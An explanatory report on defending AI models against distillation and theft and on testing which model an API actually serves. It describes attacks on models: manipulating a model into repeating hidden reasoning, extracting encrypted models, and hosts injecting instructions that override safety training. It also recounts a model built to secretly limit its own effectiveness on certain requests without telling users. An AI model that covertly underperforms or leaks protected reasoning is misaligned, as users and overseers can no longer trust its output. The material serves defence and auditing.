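Copiers value a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, more than the answer itself. Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8, 许 reports. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. In a similar OpenAI comparison on coding and defensive security tasks, the students that saw exact reasoning also did better, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block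 model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

Both companies therefore show customers at most a summary. The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, so Anthropic's API gives the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next message. Copiers found that they could get the model to write out the hidden text by changing the conversation around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators the company caught from July 2026 onwards had also manipulated the model into repeating its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

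Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. 许 describes three layers of defence.

One measure restricts access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule under which the API accepts a block of encrypted reasoning only if the customer sends it back with exactly the instructions, tools and messages that came before it. If any of these have changed, the customer gets an error or can choose to continue without the block. The rule began with accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 and covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2. On some models, only the account that produced a block, or one linked to it, can use it.

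In the second layer, a two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. According to 许, it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of honest requests. In the third layer, Anthropic charges for blocked requests, as it has since 24 September, and sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. This makes repeated guessing expensive, but customers also pay for honest requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

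The 90 to 99% reduction probably applies to reasoning rather than to everything copiers collect. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction. Copiers can still save final answers and summaries. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, and it described its evidence as early.

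If the reduction means that each dollar buys a tenth or a hundredth as much reasoning, collecting as much as the $7.5 million campaign did would now cost between $75 million and $750 million. At the upper end, copying would cost about as much as developing a model. But a copier may not need that much, since Anthropic found that distillation gave large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) also found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the copier trains the student model further by trial and error.

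OpenAI takes a similar approach. Its API drops protected reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, and classifiers check that the model isn't leaking reasoning into the commands it sends to other software. O'Shei reports that extraction attempts in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 新智元, the attackers in these tests were six AI models, so the results are better evidence of resistance to known kinds of attack than to whatever a determined company will try next.

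O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it. When a model works by itself for hours, its reasoning often contains the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and someone who can't read it may find out only after the model has done damage. Owners would reply that a summary usually serves this purpose, but they also control the summary, and customers can't compare it with the original. Hiding the reasoning also makes the bill harder to check.

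Tying the reasoning to one conversation and one account also interferes with outside checks of the model. An auditor might want to change one earlier message and see whether the model, given the same reasoning, reaches a different answer. The clinic might want an outside expert to continue a troubling conversation in the expert's own account. In both cases, the API will reject the request or run it without the reasoning, so the result won't show how the model would have responded with it.

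### Whether suspected copiers get different answers

NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to go further than blocking suspected distillers and "subtly alter responses" to them, which would make the stolen data less useful. Slightly worse answers are harder to notice than an error message, so a copier may train on them for weeks before trying something else.

The defences that 许 describes from Anthropic's October post openly return errors, remove reasoning, limit accounts or charge money, and none secretly alters an answer. The developer documentation for Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the closest case. When a customer sends in reasoning produced by another account that is no longer in good standing, the API can drop that reasoning. The request still succeeds and the model answers without it, but the API lists the dropped blocks, so the customer can check.

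Anthropic may still use hidden measures. In February, it said it was developing safeguards in the model that would make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Customers have no way to confirm that the safeguards don't make their service worse.

Anthropic has tried a secret measure for a related purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation said that the model would recognise requests about developing leading language models and limit its own effectiveness without telling the user. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust, while a hidden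 one can be narrower and flag fewer honest users.

Hidden changes are likely to hurt honest users more than copiers, even though the argument for secrecy is fair. The advisory says that the accused companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. The clinic has no such checks. If it buys access through an API gateway, which is one of the routes copiers use, it may also share an account with strangers, and another customer's behaviour could make the clinic's summaries worse. If the clinic then compared the answers with those of a trusted copy, it would find a mismatch and might accuse the gateway of substituting a cheaper model, even though the owner had altered the answers.

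### The same numbers help copiers and customers

Owners' and customers' interests conflict most directly over log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues noted that the leak they found could help customers hold a provider to account. Every score list from a model lies in the slice of space fixed by its matrix W, so a list from a model with a different W will almost certainly fall outside that slice. A customer who knew the slice could detect most substitutes with one complete list. The test would miss a host that retrained or quantized only the earlier layers, because W would stay the same.

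Ordinary customers don't get complete lists of log probabilities today, but even one log probability makes a substitute model much easier to detect. Suppose the model the clinic pays for gives the word "discharged" a probability of 0.62 at one point in a summary, and a substitute gives it 0.55. If the API returns log probabilities, a single request gives −0.48 for the right model or −0.60 for the substitute, a difference usually larger than rounding would cause. If the API returns only text, the clinic has to count how often the word appears, and it needs nearly 400 answers for an 80% chance of catching the substitute while wrongly accusing an honest host 5% of the time.

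Owners have some reason to withhold log probabilities. A student model learns more from each answer if it is also trained on the probabilities that the stronger model assigned to the alternatives. But the campaigns Anthropic describes collected text and reasoning from a service that returned no log probabilities, so withholding them didn't prevent the copying. An owner could return the log probability of the chosen token alone, with no option to adjust scores, and reveal very little about W. It could also give fuller lists to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Either would give customers much better evidence than they have now, with only a modest downside for the owner.

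| Defence | What it takes from a copier | What honest users lose as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Cheap access through false accounts | Test accounts that the host can't recognise |
| Detection of coordinated use | Whole networks of accounts at once | Freedom to repeat a prompt hundreds of times without suspicion, and some privacy |
| Hidden reasoning | The most useful training text | A view of how the model reached its answer, and a way to count the tokens billed |
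| Reasoning tied to one conversation and account | A way to recover the hidden text | Experiments that change one earlier message, and reruns by an outside expert with the reasoning intact |
| Classifiers that block extraction | Repeated attempts at low cost | A few honest requests, including some that ask how the model reasoned |
| Withheld log probabilities | The model's width, and richer training data | The quickest evidence of which model answered |
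| Secretly altered answers, as the US agencies advise | Confidence in the data collected | The ability to tell a substituted model from a deliberate change by the owner |

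## Protecting and tracing a model outside the owner's servers

API defences depend on the owner seeing every request. Once a copy of the model runs on a customer's machine or inside a phone app, the owner can no longer count queries, ban accounts or switch the model off. The owner has to build protection into the file, or find out afterwards who copied the model.

### What a copy lets the user check

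A clinic that downloads open weights can confirm which model it has by comparing hashes, without statistical tests. The model stays the same until somebody replaces the file. Even where on-premises terms require updates, the customer knows when each one arrives and can test it against the old version.

A clinic that runs an open-weight model itself pays only for electricity and machine time to test it, and can read the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many answers. The owner doesn't see the questions, so it can't treat a well-known test differently from ordinary use.

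An encrypted copy is less useful for checking the model. The clinic can hash it to see whether it has changed since the last test, but the hash won't show which model is inside.

Private, unlimited testing suits copiers too, because the owner can't see or limit the answers they collect for distillation.

### Encrypting the model file

Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model* describes how an owner can ship a model in encrypted form using Knox, the security platform on Samsung phones. The owner gives an encryption tool the finished model, a version number and a policy file listing the apps that may use the model. The tool returns an encrypted package, which the owner can put inside an app or even on a public website, because nobody can read it without the key.

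Knox sends the key separately, from a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys) to a small program in the phone's protected area. To use the model, an app opens a session, which Knox ties to that app's running process. Knox then checks the app's name, version and developer key against the policy file. If they match an entry, the small program derives a second key and passes it to a Knox system service, which decrypts the model and loads it onto the phone's chips. The app sends inputs to this service and gets outputs back, but never handles the weights. When the session ends, the service clears the model from memory, though some data can remain on a graphics chip for a while.

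The weights are unencrypted while the model runs, so someone who took over the system service might be able to copy them. The policy file blocks unapproved apps, but Samsung Knox warns owners that an approved app can still attack the model as a black box. The same access lets an honest tester check the model. If the owner approves an app that the clinic wrote, the clinic can send the model as many inputs as it likes, but through someone else's app it can run only the tests that the app's screens allow.

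Few app developers encrypt their models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, collected 403 Android apps containing models in TFLite, a common Google format, and found 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. Their software recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models, while an earlier tool recovered seven. This suggests that encryption in ordinary apps often fails once the model has to run, though the result isn't specific to Knox.

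### Marking models already in app stores

If thieves can extract the model, the owner can at least make copies recognisable. A *watermark* here is a secret behaviour planted in the model, such as giving a chosen wrong label to any picture with a small pattern in one corner. Developers usually plant it during training, but many app developers don't know how. Huang and colleagues' tool, Themis, lets an app store add the watermark after the developer has finished the app.

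The threat model involves a developer, an app store and a thief. The developer submits an app and allows the store to take it apart, but keeps the training data private. The thief downloads the app, extracts the model with known tools and puts it, perhaps encrypted, in a rival app. The store can then only feed pictures to the rival app and look at the answers.

Themis extracts the model, rebuilds it in a form that software can edit, changes some weights and repackages the app. The editing needs no training. The model's last layer multiplies its internal description of each picture by a table of weights W and adds fixed numbers b to get a score for every label:

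O = T W + b.

Here T holds the internal descriptions of the marked pictures, one per row, and O holds their scores. Themis swaps two scores in each row so that the planted label comes out on top. It calls the result O′ and solves for weights that would produce it:

W′ = T⁺ (O′ − b).

T⁺ is the pseudoinverse of T, which gives the closest available solution when no exact one exists.

Huang and colleagues tested this on three image models and four sets of pictures. They compared 100 marked models with 100 unmarked ones and set the threshold for a match at 40% of the marked pictures. The models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the store had plenty of suitable pictures. When it had none and had to synthesise them, the mark still worked on 85% of marked pictures on average, but accuracy fell by up to 12.8 points.

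Themis also marked 327 of the 403 real apps, or 81%. An app counted as a success if it kept running and showed the planted behaviour, even if it became less accurate. One of these apps identifies skin cancer and lacked the label information that the store needs to find suitable pictures. Once marked, it labels a melanoma as a different, usually harmless growth if the picture carries the secret pattern. Patients won't reproduce the pattern by accident, but they could reasonably object if protecting the developer's property made the app less accurate on ordinary pictures.

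A thief could use Themis to plant a second mark. Huang and colleagues would restrict the tool to authorised app stores, but they have published its code. They argue that the original mark would survive, but both sides could then demonstrate a working mark and would need dated records to show whose came first.

### Requiring permission for each use

A watermark does not stop a copy from running. Cheng and colleagues propose a format called OML ("open-access, monetizable and loyal"), in which anyone may hold the model file, but the model works properly only with the owner's permission.

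Suppose the clinic wants a summary of a letter x. It computes a short code h(x) that doesn't reveal the letter and sends the code to the owner. If the owner agrees, perhaps for a fee, it uses its secret key k to compute a permission for that one letter:

p = σ(h(x), k).

The clinic runs the model on its own machine with the input x and the permission p. The answer is nearly as good as the original model's if the permission is valid, and poor if it isn't. The owner collects a fee for each use without reading any patient's letter.

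The owner has to build the permission check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it ruins the model. If a separate program checked the permission and then ran the model, the clinic could delete the check because it holds the file.

Cheng and colleagues define security through two contests. In both, the attacker gets the complete protected file and N permitted answers.

- **Extraction:** the attacker tries to build a model that needs no permission. It wins if its model's answer to a new input is within a set distance of the original model's answer.
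- **Forgery:** the attacker sees a new input and tries to invent a permission for it. It wins if the protected file then gives an answer within the same distance.

A scheme is secure if every attacker with limited computing time has only a small chance of winning.

The paper proves three bounds on what is possible. The first is that no scheme can resist an attacker who has unlimited computing power and is allowed unlimited answers from the model, because the answers eventually reveal everything the model does. The second is that a secure scheme exists if *indistinguishability obfuscation* works for the model. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have designs for it, but these designs are far too slow for a language model.

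The third bound limits how many answers the owner can permit:

N < c (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here d measures the complexity of the model's family of functions, ε is the average squared error of the copy the owner wants to prevent, δ is the attacker's chance of failure, and c is a constant. An owner that wants to prevent only copies with half the error can permit about four times as many answers.

This cap does not guarantee that an attacker who stays below it will fail to learn the model, although one with enough answers above it can succeed. The theorem also assumes that the attacker learns only from the permitted answers, whereas a real copier would start from a capable model of its own and might need far fewer.

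Every way to enforce permissions has drawbacks. Running the model on encrypted data offers strong mathematical guarantees but takes roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation. Scrambling the code adds almost no computation, but a skilled attacker may undo it. Secure hardware falls between these two, if users trust its maker.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, doesn't block unauthorised use at all. The owner trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model, and a model with about 7 billion parameters could hold around 1,000 of them with little loss of ability. Hosts sign a licence, pay a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to the hosts' public services. If the expected answer comes back and the host hasn't reported that use, it loses its deposit. A host that leaves a share α of its queries unreported escapes n checks with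 probability

(1 − α)ⁿ.

At 10% unreported and 50 checks, the host escapes about 0.5% of the time.

About half or more of the secret pairs survived ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). Inspectors can query only services they can reach, though, so they could catch a company that resells the model but not a clinic that runs it privately on its own premises. Someone who stole the file also would not have paid a deposit.

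### A different copy for each customer

If an owner sells the same file to 20 hospitals and it later appears online, the owner can't tell which copy leaked. *CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) solves this by giving every customer a slightly different model, together with a *passport* and a certificate. The passport is a block of numbers that the model needs in order to work.

Some layers in an image model rescale the signal that passes through them. They subtract its mean μ, divide by its standard deviation s, and then apply a scale γ and a shift β:

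x′ = γ (x − μ) / s + β.

In CHIP, the layer's scale γ and shift β depend on the passport. With the wrong passport, the layer applies the wrong values, and the errors spread through the rest of the model.

The owner also wants every copy to carry the same signature without retraining the model for each customer. CHIP does this with a *chameleon hash*, which lets whoever holds a secret key find as many inputs as they like that give the same result. Finding even two such inputs is infeasible with an ordinary hash. The owner hashes its own passport together with a copyright notice, and trains the model to carry the result as a pattern of plus and minus signs in certain internal values. The owner then uses the secret key to create customer passports and certificates that hash to the same signature. Making five customer copies took six to ten minutes on one graphics chip.

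If a copy leaks, a court or other authority can check the owner's claim with four tests:

1. The claimant's passport makes the suspect model work.
2. At least 95% of the signature's signs appear in the model.
3. The passport and certificate hash to that signature.
4. The certificate decodes into a readable copyright notice.

A genuine customer can pass the first three tests but not the fourth, because customers' certificates decode to nonsense. Once the claim succeeds, the owner tries each customer's passport on the leaked copy to see which one makes it work.

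Xu and colleagues made five copies of a model that sorts pictures into ten categories. With the right passport, each copy was about as accurate as the unprotected model, at 95%. With another customer's passport, accuracy fell below 21%. They also tested an attacker who had a genuine passport and 30% of the training data. The attacker's forged passports reproduced the signature perfectly, so the signature alone would have been poor proof of ownership. But the forgeries hashed to the right signs only about half the time, as random guesses would.

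The authority has to replace some of the suspect model's layers, so it needs access to the model's internals. A company that offers the model only through an API would have to hand over the model itself. The passport identifies whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, because a hospital might have been hacked. The tests covered image and graph classifiers far smaller than a modern language model.

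### Recognising a language model from its answers

An owner that suspects a rival's chatbot usually sees only text. It can look for a *fingerprint*, a pattern of behaviour that the model already has, so the method works even on weights that left the owner's hands years ago. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, build theirs from multiple-choice questions:

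1. The owner asks its own model a question and records the answer, say B.
2. It picks another answer that the model considers very unlikely, say D.
3. A search program uses the model's weights to find a string of tokens that, placed before the question, pushes the model towards D. The string may look like gibberish.
4. The owner keeps the prompt if D was unlikely enough without the string and likely enough with it. It can also repeat the prompt to check that the model keeps choosing D.
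5. The owner sends 20 such prompts to the suspect service and counts the planned answers.

A model fine-tuned from the owner's should respond to the strange string much as the original does, while a model trained independently is unlikely to.

Step 4 uses the log-odds of D, where q is the probability that the model chooses it:

L = log(q / (1 − q)).

The fingerprint's margin is the smaller of L with the string and −L without it. If the string raises D from 5% to 90%, the two values are 2.20 and 2.94, so the margin is 2.20. The owner stops searching once the margin reaches a preset minimum, because Wu and colleagues found that very strong strings also influence unrelated models.

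They tested the method on four open models, each with 9 to 16 known derivatives and 8 to 11 unrelated models for comparison. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. It averaged 0.986, compared with 0.913 for the best of three earlier methods. It was 1.0 for three of the models and 0.944 for Llama 3.

A single score can be weak evidence even when the AUC is high. Derivatives of Llama 3 gave the planned answer 45% of the time on average, compared with 29% for unrelated models. An unrelated model with a 29% chance on each prompt would give at least nine planned answers out of 20 (45%) about 9% of the time. The scores also changed with the setting. When Wu and colleagues queried a genuine Llama 3 model through a commercial gateway, it gave only 29% of the planned answers, while three unrelated models gave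 between 0% and 12%. The Llama 3 model still scored highest, but a threshold chosen in the laboratory could have failed to identify it.

The fingerprint can also pass to a student model through distillation. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 answers from a Mistral model, and the Llama model's detection score rose from 0.31 to 0.88. This helps an owner catch distillers, although detection was probably easier because the training questions resembled the fingerprint questions. But the owner can't tell from a match whether someone stole the file or trained a student on the model's answers, and the owner's legal claims in those two cases are very different.

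The prompts have to stay secret. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on leaked prompts, it eventually stopped giving the planned answers to those prompts, but it still gave many of the planned answers to prompts that hadn't leaked. An owner that reveals some prompts to prove its case therefore needs to keep others secret.

### A test with proven error bounds

A court would want to know how often an ownership test is wrong. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on the error rate of a test that compares *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent its inputs. The owner adds random noise to its model's embeddings before offering the model to customers. It later measures the *mutual information* between its embeddings and a suspect model's, which is how much knowing one set reveals about the other.

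The noise puts an upper limit on the mutual information:

β = nΔ² / (2σ²).

Here n is the number of inputs, Δ is the largest difference between the embeddings of two neighbouring inputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A copy should come close to β, while an unrelated model should stay well below it. The owner sets a threshold τ between 0 and β and accuses any model above it. The chance of missing a real copy is at most

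exp(−2v (I − τ)² / C²),

where v is the number of test inputs, I is the copy's true mutual information and C is the most that one input can change the measurement. A similar bound on false accusations also shrinks exponentially as v grows. If the bound starts at 10%, doubling the number of test inputs reduces it to 1%, and doubling again reduces it to 0.01%, as long as nothing else changes.

The method perfectly separated copies from unrelated models for four image classifier designs. Four earlier methods had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.80. The noise reduced accuracy only slightly, from 95.7% to 94.7% for one model.

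The method's weak point is its definition of an unrelated model, which Shen and colleagues take to be one trained from scratch on unrelated data. Rival language models are trained on much of the same web text, so their embeddings may have a lot in common even if nobody copied anything. If an independently trained model's true mutual information is above the threshold, testing more inputs makes a false accusation more likely. The method also needs the suspect model's embeddings, which a text API doesn't return, so the owner would need its operator's help or a court order.

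### Token counts as cheap evidence

Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained. If two models use the same *tokenizer*, the software that splits text into tokens, their counts for the same prompt should differ only by a fixed amount, such as the length of hidden instructions. An owner could compare these counts for a few cents.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether token counts reveal which models belong to the same family. For each pair of models, Chen sent the same 30 texts to both, calculated the difference in token counts for each text, and recorded the share of texts with the most common difference. The pair's score was the average of that share over three runs. On the 12 pairs used to develop the test, a threshold of 0.725 separated related from unrelated pairs without a mistake. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of related pairs caught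 and the share of unrelated pairs cleared, was therefore 1.00.

Chen then tested 12 new pairs at the same threshold. Only six returned enough data, because some services limited requests or left out the counts. The test identified two of the four related pairs, missing a pair of Qwen 3.8 models and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models. It correctly identified both unrelated pairs, but with so few cases, the true rate for unrelated pairs could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

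Chen studied a different signal from the ones Wu and Shen and their colleagues used, so this failure doesn't refute their methods, but it is a good reason to distrust any fingerprint whose perfect score comes from the models its designers tuned it on. Chen concludes that matching counts are good evidence of a shared tokenizer and a shared way of packaging requests, but not of shared weights. Anyone can train a new model with a public tokenizer, and a dishonest gateway can rewrite the counts.

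### How an ownership claim can be false

Each kind of evidence has at least one innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Access to the suspect model | How an innocent party could match |
|---|---|---|
| Planted watermark | Its answers | The claimant took the innocent party's model and marked it |
| CHIP passport | Its internal layers | The customer's copy leaked through a hack |
| Multiple-choice fingerprint | Its answers | Luck, or a common ancestor |
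| Similar embeddings | Its internal values | Both companies trained on much the same data |
| Matching token counts | The counts its API reports | Both companies use the same public tokenizer |

Luck matters more when an owner tests many services. Suppose it tests 100, five of which run copies of its model, and accuses every service that gives at least nine of the 20 planned answers. At the average rates for Llama 3, it would accuse about three of the five services running copies and about nine of the 95 innocent ones.

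If a company fine-tunes an open model and fingerprints its version, the fingerprint may also match another company's model because both inherited the behaviour from the same base model. Testing the base model and several of its other derivatives would expose the false match.

Wu and colleagues' method needs only a model's weights, so a dishonest claimant could download a rival's open model, build fingerprint prompts from it and accuse the rival of copying. The rival's model would easily match the fingerprints, because they were built from it.

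Dated commitments are the best protection against this. The owner can publish a hash of its prompts, planned answers, scoring rule and threshold before the suspect model comes out. If a dispute arises, the owner reveals the contents, and anyone can check them against the hash. Wu and colleagues recommend fixing the threshold in advance and calibrating it on unrelated models not used in the final test. Chen's rule, which treats a blocked request or missing count as no evidence either way, is also worth adopting.

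A high score should then lead to an inspection before anyone decides whether the accusation is true. An auditor bound by confidentiality could compare the two sets of weights and read the accused company's training records without showing either side the other's model. An inspection would provide much stronger evidence than any set of answers, but the owner can't get that evidence alone.

### The dispute over Cursor and Kimi K2.5

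The best-known licensing dispute of 2026 began without any of these methods. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added condition. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi in the announcement. Bloomberg had reported that Cursor's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, more than eight times the licence's threshold.

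A developer who posts as Fynn soon looked at Cursor's API traffic and found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". It seemed to refer to a version of Kimi K2.5 with further reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Yulun Du, who led pretraining at Moonshot, then posted that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's and asked why Cursor was neither respecting the licence nor paying. Du later deleted the post.

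Cursor confirmed the model's origin within days. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, that this base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model, and that Cursor was following the licence through its agreement with the company that hosted the model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the announcement. Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

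The identifier was better evidence than the tokenizer match. Cursor could have trained its own model with Kimi's public tokenizer, but it had little reason to name such a model after Kimi. But the discovery depended on a stray identifier that Cursor could have changed in minutes. If Cursor had changed it, outsiders would have had only the tokenizer match and possibly a behavioural fingerprint, which Cursor's extensive further training might have weakened.

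Du was right about where the model came from but apparently didn't know about the arrangement with Fireworks. A fingerprint couldn't have settled whether Cursor broke the licence, because that depended on a private contract. Its terms aren't public, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' statements. If the contract replaced the public terms, Cursor had no duty to display the name. Moonshot had the most reason to complain, and its endorsement effectively ended the dispute.

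The model's origin later became a geopolitical concern. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and in November two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Faisal (2026) writes in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere, Cursor's developer, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. If it does, lawmakers may ask for evidence that its next model doesn't descend from one, and the model name shown in API traffic wouldn't be enough.

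## Testing which model an API serves and what it bills

A customer checking a service needs a test that detects any change to the model, since a quantized or retrained version isn't the one it is paying for, whereas an owner looking for stolen copies needs a fingerprint that survives further training. The customer usually sees only the model's text output, pays for every test question, and has to allow for a host that is trying to fool the test.

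### Comparing two piles of answers

The null hypothesis is that P_actual = P_spec, which is true if the host is honest. The tester collects some answers, calculates how unlikely they would be under that hypothesis, and rejects it if they are too unlikely. The tester also sets the false alarm rate, which is how often the test flags an honest host, usually at 5%. The test's *power* is its chance of catching a particular substitute model. With a 5% false alarm rate, a test with 5% power is worthless because it flags the substitute no more often than it flags an honest host.

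Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy:

1. The user picks 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from both sources, with the same settings.
2. For every two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token. If each word is one token, "The patient went home on Monday" and "The patient went home on Friday" match in five positions out of six.
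3. The program averages these counts for pairs within the trusted pile (A), pairs within the service's pile (B), and pairs with one answer from each (C). It then computes D = A + B − 2C.
4. It shuffles all the answers, deals them into two random piles and computes D again, perhaps 1,000 times.
5. It rejects the null hypothesis if the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

D is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*. If both piles come from the same model, answers match across the piles about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. If answers match in 20 positions on average within each pile but only 18 across them, D is 4. The shuffling in step 4, called a permutation test, shows how large D gets by chance.

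With 250 answers from each source and at most 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models. It also detected a fine-tuned Llama model more than half the time after a single pass through the training data, even when that data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the test on four Llama models served by nine companies. It flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (each endpoint is one model offered by one host) and cost less than $1 per endpoint. Some flagged endpoints were further from Meta's published weights than an entirely different model would have been.

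### When one request in five goes elsewhere

A host can make itself harder to catch by substituting only some of the time. Suppose the clinic's host sends 20% of requests to a cheaper model, chosen at random. The test in effect turns each model's answers into an average profile, a long list of numbers. Call the promised model's profile μ and the substitute's ν. The service's profile is then 0.8μ + 0.2ν, which differs from the promised one by

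(0.8μ + 0.2ν) − μ = 0.2(ν − μ).

D is the square of this distance, so it falls to 0.2² = 0.04, or 4% of its value under full substitution. The random noise in D is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers. To detect a signal 25 times smaller equally well, the clinic needs about 25 times as many answers, or 6,250 from each source instead of 250.

The number of answers needed to detect substitution grows as 1/q², where q is the share of requests the host diverts to another model. At 5%, the clinic would need 100,000 answers, 400 times as many as if the host diverted every request. If the host halves the share it diverts, it gives up half of its extra profit, but the clinic needs four times as many answers.

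Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models. When only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the equality test's power was about 5%, no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version. The 77.4% median is much higher, but it covers several kinds of change, some of them easy to detect. Gao and colleagues detected an 8-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only 7% of the time in a harder version of their own test, which compared letters instead of tokens.

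### Asking each question only once

A host could notice a user repeatedly asking the same 25 questions. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sending each prompt to the API once and repeating it only on a local copy of the model. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary traffic.

1. The tester sends 100 prompts to the service and gets one answer to each.
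2. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The local copy also scores every answer. At each position it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made up entirely of the model's first choices scores zero, and less typical answers score higher.
4. For each prompt, the tester finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

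r = (L + U·E) / 100.

L is the number of local answers with a lower score, E is the number with an equal score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

5. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester sorts them and measures how far they are from an even spread:

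ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

Here n is the number of prompts, rᵢ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that value would be if the values were evenly spaced. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if ω² is above the 95th percentile of the values an honest host would produce.

Zhu and colleagues average power over every substitution share from zero to 100%, so their figures aren't detection rates for any one share. Against 4-bit versions, the rank test averaged 0.39 for a Gemma model, 0.59 for a Mistral model and 0.64 for a Llama model. The equality test, with the same number of requests, averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Both tests were good at catching a host that secretly added instructions to make the model ignore its safety training. Neither reliably detected 8-bit versions, and the rank test averaged 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral, the rate expected from false alarms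 alone.

The clinic could run this test on an open-weight model if it had somewhere to run the model or could hire someone who did. It couldn't test a closed model this way, because step 3 requires the weights.

### Other checks that miss quantization

Cai and colleagues found that text classifiers could not tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit quantised versions. They trained four classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open models. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve. The same kind of classifier had earlier told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

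Asking the model what it is works no better. The models usually named their model family and developer but stated their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. When the host added a hidden instruction saying "You are LLaMA", non-LLaMA models mostly identified themselves as LLaMA.

Quantization barely changes published test scores either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 78.2% of a broad set of exam questions correctly, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit version did better, with 33.2% against 29.6%. Quantization is probably harmless for many uses, but a clinic can learn little from these averages about rare errors in long medical summaries. If it paid for the unquantized model and was served the 8-bit version, it also didn't get what it paid for.

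Cai and colleagues have changed their position on log probabilities. In an earlier version of their paper, they described them as the strongest software evidence, able to reveal quantization and small version changes if the user has a copy of the model to compare with. They also showed that the same weights gave slightly different values on different graphics chips and with different software, especially in the first few tokens. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they concluded that this variation makes the method unworkable on commercial services, and they recommended secure hardware instead. The values can also change with how a busy server groups the requests it processes together. Log probabilities may still expose a model whose values are very different, but the clinic shouldn't count on them to catch a quantized one.

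### Honest hosts that fail

Hosts that run the right weights don't all run them the same way. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the equality test flagged the service every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the team put the space back, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

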